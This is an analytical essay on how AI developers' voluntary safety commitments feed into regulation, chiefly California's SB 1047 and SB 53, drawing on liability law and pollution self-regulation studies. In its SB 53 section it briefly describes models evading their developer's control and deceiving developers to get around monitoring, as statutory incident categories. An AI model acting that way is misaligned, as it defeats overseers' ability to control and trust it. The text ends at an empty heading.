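# How industry safety commitments shape the content of AI regulation

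## How a company's promise can become a legal rule

AI companies publish promises about how they will test, secure and limit their systems. Some of these promises have later appeared, in similar words, in statutes and codes of practice. Others may have helped persuade legislators that no statute was needed. A law can match a promise for several reasons, and the company is responsible for the match in only some cases, so claims that industry influenced AI regulation are hard to prove.

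A safety commitment is a developer's public promise, not required by law, about testing, securing, limiting or withholding its AI systems. Most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each law sets its own threshold of computing power or revenue for who counts as a frontier developer. These companies' products now include AI agents, which take actions by themselves over many steps, such as running code or using websites.

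The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained a typical rule. If a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic would release it only with tighter protections, including filters to block requests for such help and stronger security against theft of the model. Although no statute required it, Anthropic applied these protections to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had this capability.

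### What the law already asks of developers

Much of the law that applies to these companies is older than AI. Under negligence law, a person or company must pay for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), a court asks whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected, and whether that precaution would have prevented the harm. The level of caution that the court expects is called the standard of care. The newsletter fathomai stresses that a company is liable only if the risk it took was unreasonable. Even so, the legal-affairs site Lawfare concludes that frontier developers already have considerable exposure to liability.

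Some scholars write the negligence test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is its size and B is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a developer skips a $200,000 test and so leaves open a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so skipping the test is negligent under this formula. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which gives the formula, notes that scholars dispute it. Estimates of P are also close to guesses for the catastrophes that AI laws aim to prevent.

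Strict liability is harsher because the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Recklessness, a graver fault than negligence, means knowingly taking a serious risk. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer that followed an accepted industry standard has some defence to a charge of recklessness, provided that the standard stands up to "logical scrutiny". A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed one that would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they opted in to oversight by private bodies.

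### Five routes from promise to law

The simplest way for legislators to regulate a fast-moving technology is to turn what the leading companies already do into a legal duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, compares nine schemes for governing frontier AI up to June 2026: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the commitments companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

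A company may have commercial reasons to welcome a law that codifies what it already does. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, said large firms may want such a law because they would spend little more on compliance while their competitors had to catch up.

A statute can also let a company decide what to promise and require only that it keep the promise. California's SB 53 largely works this way, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague framework is hard to breach and a strict one would put them under a heavier legal duty than their rivals. Unless the statute also sets minimum requirements, a developer can reduce its legal duty by rewriting its framework.

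The third route is through the courts, which treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care. In the leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs towing coal barges towards New York in March 1928 each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed a forecast that would have sent them into shelter. Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device. Where practice was split, a court could say that the firms with radios were right "and the others too slack".

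By that reasoning, if one company tests its models for a dangerous capability before release and a competitor does not, someone injured by the competitor's model can cite the first company's tests as proof that the precaution was available. How much weight a court would give this is less clear. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes the strong view that documents such as the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 help to define accepted practice, so a developer that keeps poor records of its safety tests, or has no plan for halting a dangerous project, may already be in breach of its duty.

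Past cases suggest that standards have a weaker effect. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms. Complying with a standard was almost never enough to win a case for the defendant, and breaching one was rarely enough to lose it. They expect AI standards to carry even less authority than most, because the standards are arriving before engineers have much experience of accidents. Expert witnesses will cite them, and juries will weigh them with the other evidence. The sample is fairly small, as Hurwitz and Lu say, but it shows what judges have done, whereas *Catastrophic Liability* argues about what they ought to do. Breaking a promise matters more in court once a legislature has written it into law because, as Lawfare points out, judges often treat the violation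 of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

Companies also lobby directly over the wording of laws. Industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. They add that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so a developer's safety commitments are a poor guide to what its lobbyists ask for. Lobbying can also remove provisions from a bill. California and New York dropped requirements to hire outside evaluators from draft laws amid industry opposition, according to CSIS, though Illinois kept one.

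Finally, a voluntary pledge may remove the pressure for a law. This route is the hardest to observe because, if no law passes, there is no legal text to compare with the pledge. Economists have worked out the mechanism in most detail for pollution.

### When a pledge takes the place of a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats politics as a market that the public can choose to enter. Consumers would gain from stricter pollution rules, but they must spend time and money organising and lobbying to get them, so they will act only if the gain is large enough. A firm that foresees this can clean up voluntarily before they organise, which reduces how much a law would add. It needs to clean up only until a campaign is no longer worthwhile for consumers.

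Suppose a law would provide safety worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 30. Without voluntary measures, the public would gain a net 70 by campaigning, so it campaigns. If companies volunteer measures worth 71, the law would add only 29, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. In general, companies can prevent the law by offering slightly more than its value minus the cost of campaigning for it. The voluntary measures therefore provide less safety than the law would have, and the gap is larger when it is harder for the public to organise.

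Nobody loses in this example. The public ends up with 71, instead of the 70 it would have had after a successful campaign, and the companies avoid the cost of the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues note that the companies keep the public out of politics by making people better off, whereas in ordinary competition an established firm keeps a newcomer out by making entry unprofitable.

The theory predicts more voluntary action when the threat of regulation grows. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat. Where membership rose, firms cut their releases. This is good evidence that firms respond to political pressure, but only indirect evidence that the cuts stopped a law from passing.

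A voluntary agreement can also result from the failure of a stronger measure, rather than cause it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled agreements in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Governments may fall back on these weak tools when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives firms have for going beyond the law, such as avoiding future liability and heading off boycotts. They also include prompting tighter standards that raise rivals' costs, in which case a company wants its promise to become law.

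The model is also hard to apply to promises because its firms actually reduce their pollution, and the public can see that they have. A promise that nobody can check might reduce political pressure just as much while requiring much less of the company.

The American chemical industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which comprised ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of environmental programme firms should run but set no pollution targets. Each firm chose its own targets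 and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used mandatory emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 American facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were from that estimate.

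Firms that polluted heavily for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at the same rate.

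King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. A firm with a poor record gains the most from a membership that makes it look like other firms (economists call this adverse selection), and once it has joined, it can ease off if nobody inspects (moral hazard). Membership might even help in court, as evidence that the firm had followed accepted practice. However, the study's models explain little of the variation between firms, and members may have looked dirtier simply because they reported more carefully. Toxic releases are also only one of the things the codes covered.

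The nuclear power industry is a useful comparison because its self-regulation seems to have worked. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with a large reduction in accident risk. But the institute could rely on a federal regulator with the power to punish. The institute twice passed its assessments to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs such sanctions from "informed outsiders". The chemical industry moved some way in that direction. It replied to the study that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

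Under safety frameworks, as under the Responsible Care codes, each company picks its own thresholds and mostly judges its own compliance. Outsiders also have less information to work with. King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law had made factories report their emissions for a decade. The 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven AI companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

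### What researchers know about capture

People who distrust these arrangements often speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads to regulation that serves the industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make an industry prone to capture, including rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and concentrated resources. The AI industry meets all of these conditions. Wei and colleagues split the concept into two parts: the outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence produced it. A charge of capture has to prove both, so neither a bad law nor industry lobbying is enough on its own.

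In a classic 1971 theory, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms seek heavy regulation to keep newcomers out. Commentators often have this theory in mind when a large AI developer calls for rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* casts doubt on whether it fits, because technology companies have seldom lobbied for such regulation in recent decades.

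Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared weak regulation, or none, and only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against their competitors. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The experts most often said that industry exerts influence through agenda-setting (15 interviews), ahead of direct advocacy (13) and academia (10). Several connected agenda-setting with safety commitments. An executive at a US think tank said that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. Yet most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews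 took place before any of the state frontier laws had passed, so they are evidence about how influence works but cannot settle how those laws turned out.

In a later paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Their list is also much broader than Wei and colleagues' definition, since it includes companies hyping their technology or breaking existing law. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs.

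*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by swamping them with technical material. They did not study private meetings, however, and nearly all the binding frontier rules in the United States have come from state legislatures, where a company can put its case to a bill's sponsor in person.

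### Telling influence from coincidence

None of this research can establish whether a particular company caused a particular clause. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching a group's preferences does not by itself prove capture, and the same is true of any other kind of influence. The inquiry into each rule therefore has to start with a dated record of which company promised or requested what, and what the final text says. A match can be evidence of influence only if the promise or request came before the text.

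Even then, the match can have other causes. Some rules originate with lawmakers or other government officials. The computing-power threshold in most of the state bills, for instance, goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to CSIS. An incident can also push companies and legislators towards the same remedy at the same time. Companies also promise what they expect the law to require. A developer that publishes a framework while a bill is pending may be copying the bill, even though the law will seem to have copied the framework because it passed later.

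CSIS suggests another possibility, which it calls coevolution. The same few companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic between 2023 and 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's first frontier bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote a report on frontier AI for California's governor. When such people carry an idea from one forum to the next, it may be impossible to say which company it came from.

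Some kinds of evidence can still tell these explanations apart. An odd phrase or an exact number that moves from a company's letter into the next draft is stronger evidence of influence than a shared interest in "risk assessment", which everyone had. Disagreement among developers also helps, because a general consensus can't easily explain a text that adopts one developer's position over the others'. Statements by a bill's sponsor about why a clause changed are better still, although sponsors have reasons to flatter their allies and play down concessions. Where a company wanted something left out, the evidence of its success is in the earlier drafts rather than the final text.

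## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and Anthropic's amendments

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, was the state's first attempt to regulate frontier AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. In July, Anthropic sent legislators a detailed list of requested changes. That list and the versions of the bill from before and after Wiener responded provide an unusually full record of a company trying to change a bill.

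### The bill before August

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance", a standard short of certainty, that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

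A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue safety standards, review yearly certificates of compliance and, from 2027, update the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. A senior officer of the company would have to sign each certificate under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 the company would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. The Attorney General could sue over any breach, even a harmless one. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first breach and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

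Much of this resembled what companies had already promised. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made" (Andrews, *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*). He wanted a legal duty because nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024).

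### Anthropic's fifteen requests

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which was due to consider the bill next. Anthropic did not support the current text but promised to support the bill if legislators made all of the changes it requested. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own. It also likened the bill's protocols to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had found a reasonable burden for a company of its size.

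Anthropic's main objection was to the state enforcing detailed standards so early. The company had spent months drafting its own safety policy, yet found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It argued that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily demand the wrong precautions. It proposed instead that companies write and publish their own protocols, and that the state check only that they did so and were honest about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to take reasonable measures against misuse because they can train a model to refuse destructive requests, whereas a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent a terrorist from using its product.

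Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, when the bill passed Wicks's committee. The table compares Anthropic's six main requests, followed by nine smaller ones, with the text the California Legislature (2024) passed at the end of the month.

| Anthropic's request | Final text of the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only on missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited the largest fines to actual harm or imminent risk, but allowed court orders for any breach | Partly accepted |
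| Treat the quality of a protocol as a factor in judging reasonable care | Listed it among four factors | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved its main powers to an existing agency | Partly accepted |
| Drop uniform public prices for models and computing power | Dropped them | Accepted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of a protocol | Still protected reports about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |
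| Demand less exact and reproducible test plans before training | Required replicable records of tests before release instead | Partly accepted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before its formal assessment | Exempted use for evaluation | Accepted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Removed them | Accepted |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations, and the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Kept the catch-all; made an exception only for conflicts with federal contracts | Mostly refused |
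| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Required this, and gave the Attorney General access to the full text | Accepted |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Still covered contractors, but let their staff use the developer's complaints process | Partly accepted |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the modification cost $10 million or 10% of the original, whichever was greater | Set the threshold at $10 million | Partly accepted |
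| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but did not add secure storage | Partly accepted |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents, not 72 hours | Kept 72 hours | Refused |

Anthropic got five requests in full and six in part. The Division's closure changed relatively little, because the state's Government Operations Agency took over the computing threshold, safety guidance and rules for auditors, and a supervising Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine.

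Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Developers would be judged on their conduct instead of having to provide some confidence about the outcome. Anthropic had criticised the old standard and wanted courts to consider reasonable care after a catastrophe, but the amended bill made it a duty from before training began.

Wiener limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could still have acted against a company that published no protocol or lied about it, even if nobody had been hurt. In the final text, the fines based on training costs applied only if a breach caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other breaches, the Attorney General's main remedy was a court order. The July draft had allowed such orders only after harm or when risk was imminent, but the final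 text dropped that condition.

### Who caused the changes

There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill. Its letter came three weeks before the amendments, and Wiener publicly credited the company. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) quotes Wiener's statement that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not all of them. He also said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry", which makes it harder to tell which changes were due to Anthropic.

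The clearest trace of Anthropic's proposals is the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The July draft measured fine-tuning only by computing power. Anthropic proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, and the $10 million figure then appeared in the bill. Yet Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors,osited a different purpose in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presenting the threshold as protection for open-source developers, who build on models that others have released freely. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have supplied the number for a threshold meant to protect those developers. Wiener did not adopt the 10% alternative, which for a $1 billion model would have exempted modifications costing up to $100 million.

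Other matches are weaker evidence. Most of the factors for judging reasonable care were already in the July draft, although they look like a direct response to Anthropic's letter. That draft directed the Division to propose jury instructions on whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar companies. The amendments moved this test, with the same wording, into the main body of the bill.

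Start-ups had also attacked the perjury clause. More than 130 founders signed a letter, circulated by the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener disputed this reading, but The Markup reported that he told a Y Combinator audience in July he was open to dropping the Division. Calvin attributed the end of the pricing rule to both start-ups and larger companies. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener about the bill's effect on open-source developers, and several of the amendments a week later concerned those developers.

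OpenAI's conduct also helped shape the bill's whistleblower rules. Legislators expanded them in June, after current and former staff of OpenAI and Google called for more protection. Vox had also reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their stock options. OpenAI said it had since removed those terms. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said she helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled by such agreements. Anthropic tried to narrow the rules, mostly without success.

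### Whether the amendments weakened the bill

Some people thought the amendments had weakened the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill both before and after it was amended, called the changes "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for academics or open-source developers.

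The bill's enforcement did become weaker. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, but the state could no longer fine a careless developer until harm had happened or was imminent. Fear of a later penalty is an imperfect deterrent. A first fine of $10 million is small compared with $500 million of damage, and although the state could also seek damages, a company might be unable to pay them after a large enough disaster.

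The rules on disclosure and auditing became stricter, however. The July draft required developers to send their protocols to the Division. The final text required them to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports. It also moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026 and gave the state power to set binding rules for auditors. Anthropic's letter had requested only one of these changes, the publication of protocols.

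Anthropic's changes probably made the bill more workable. Courts have long experience with reasonable care, and a new agency might well have set bad standards in a field with few established practices. But most of the changes reduced the state's power to act before a disaster. That loss could have been justified if Anthropic's letter improved the bill's chances, since the stricter version might never have become law. The later vote gives little evidence that the letter helped. The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 9 in August, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, so the bill met more opposition there than the stricter version had in May. Nobody can know whether the original would have passed Wicks's committee.

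### Where the developers stood

Anthropic got only some of the changes it requested, and it gave the amended bill qualified support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a second letter about the bill, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom, on 21 August. In it, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and it did not directly ask Newsom to sign. It approved of requiring companies to adopt protocols and be honest about them, and of tying their liability to the quality of those protocols. It warned that disclosure alone would let a company announce very weak precautions and risk nothing worse than public disapproval.

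Some of Anthropic's remaining objections concerned enforcement. Auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the loosely defined duty of reasonable care, under rules set by a state agency. The Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic also repeated its complaints about customer checks, short reporting deadlines and broad whistleblower protections, though it expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers with restraint.

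OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day. It argued that the federal government should handle the national security questions raised by frontier AI, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It described the voluntary commitments that it and other developers had made to the White House as part of the progress already under way. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill in the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Two former OpenAI employees told Newsom that the company claimed to be voluntarily following most of the requirements it was opposing. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position.

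Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta releases its Llama models for others to build on, and it feared being held responsible for what those people did with them. In June it complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with all of them, said California should pass the bill and that he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years.

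OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, had published safety frameworks similar to the protocols in the bill. These promises gave Wiener material for the bill but did not commit the companies to supporting it. Business groups used such promises to argue against the bill. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition told legislators that many of its members had signed the White House commitments because they favoured a national approach.

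### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than their risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used it in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He argued that regulation had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

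The first of these objections closely resembles one in the Chamber's alert, that the bill equated size with risk and would leave cheaper, more efficient models unchecked. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the Chamber influenced Newsom, because the argument was common. Mozilla and its co-signatories, for example, had also criticised the computing thresholds. Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also did not cite the companies' voluntary commitments as a reason to do without a law. His published reasons therefore do not show that the pledges stopped the bill, although they are not a record of what companies told him in private.

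In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi attacked Newsom's preference for regulating how people use AI. He argued that once a developer has built an unsafe system, the state has no practical way to enforce limits on its use. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI, and Wiener returned the following year with a narrower bill, SB 53.

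## California's SB 53, which holds developers to their own safety plans

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect the following January. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it made California the first state with a law specifically for the safety of frontier AI. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what to promise in it.

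### From an expert report to a signed law

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise the state on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June 2025 and took no position on any bill.

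The group's central idea was "trust but verify". Developers understand their own models best, so the state should use their expertise, but outsiders need some way to check their claims. The case for verification drew on the history of the tobacco and oil industries, which had misrepresented what they knew about the harm their products did. The group recommended public disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Since many leading companies had already published safety frameworks, it also wanted policy to ensure that developers followed them.

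When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July, soon after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, he added the rules for developers. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said that these rules drew on the expert report and codified the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

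Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet objections from its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the main changes. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm. Winshell (2025) likewise reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

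### What the statute requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that, when the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. It adds that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to manipulate than comparable American models.

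The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
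- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere.

SB 53 does not separately define loss of control. Its opening findings list loss of control among the possible dangers of advanced AI, but its incident rules cover only a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". If a model escapes its developer's limits and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the escape as a loss of control.

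A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, its security against model theft, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and review it at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification.

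With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

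Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), if someone dies or is injured as a result;
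- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

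Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

### What the law copied and what it added

The legislature acknowledged industry's influence in the statute, finding that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The table compares parts of the law with earlier company documents, as described by Bommasani and colleagues and by GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

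| Subject | Earlier company practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | OpenAI rated risks as medium or high, Anthropic used numbered safety levels, and Google had "critical capability levels" | Requires thresholds, in several tiers if the company wishes, but does not set them |
| Types of risk | OpenAI rated its models for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy | Covers similar types, and adds numbers for casualties and damage |
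| Reports on new models | Developers published "system cards" or "model cards" | Requires certain contents, and accepts a system card or model card as the report |
| Revising the framework | Anthropic promised regular updates | Requires a yearly review and a published justification for material changes |
| Pausing | Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place | Has no such requirement |

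The law therefore copied the form of the frameworks much more closely than their strictness. For instance, Google's threshold for cyberattacks in early 2025 was a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. SB 53 requires Google to have a threshold, but allows it to choose a much higher one. The law's main additions were legal force, incident reports to the state and whistleblower protection.

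The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added capability thresholds to the bill in an earlier round of amendments, citing the expert report. The experts had quoted the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Industry practice clearly shaped the law through this indirect route, but this does not show that any one company obtained the clause.

### What the companies asked for

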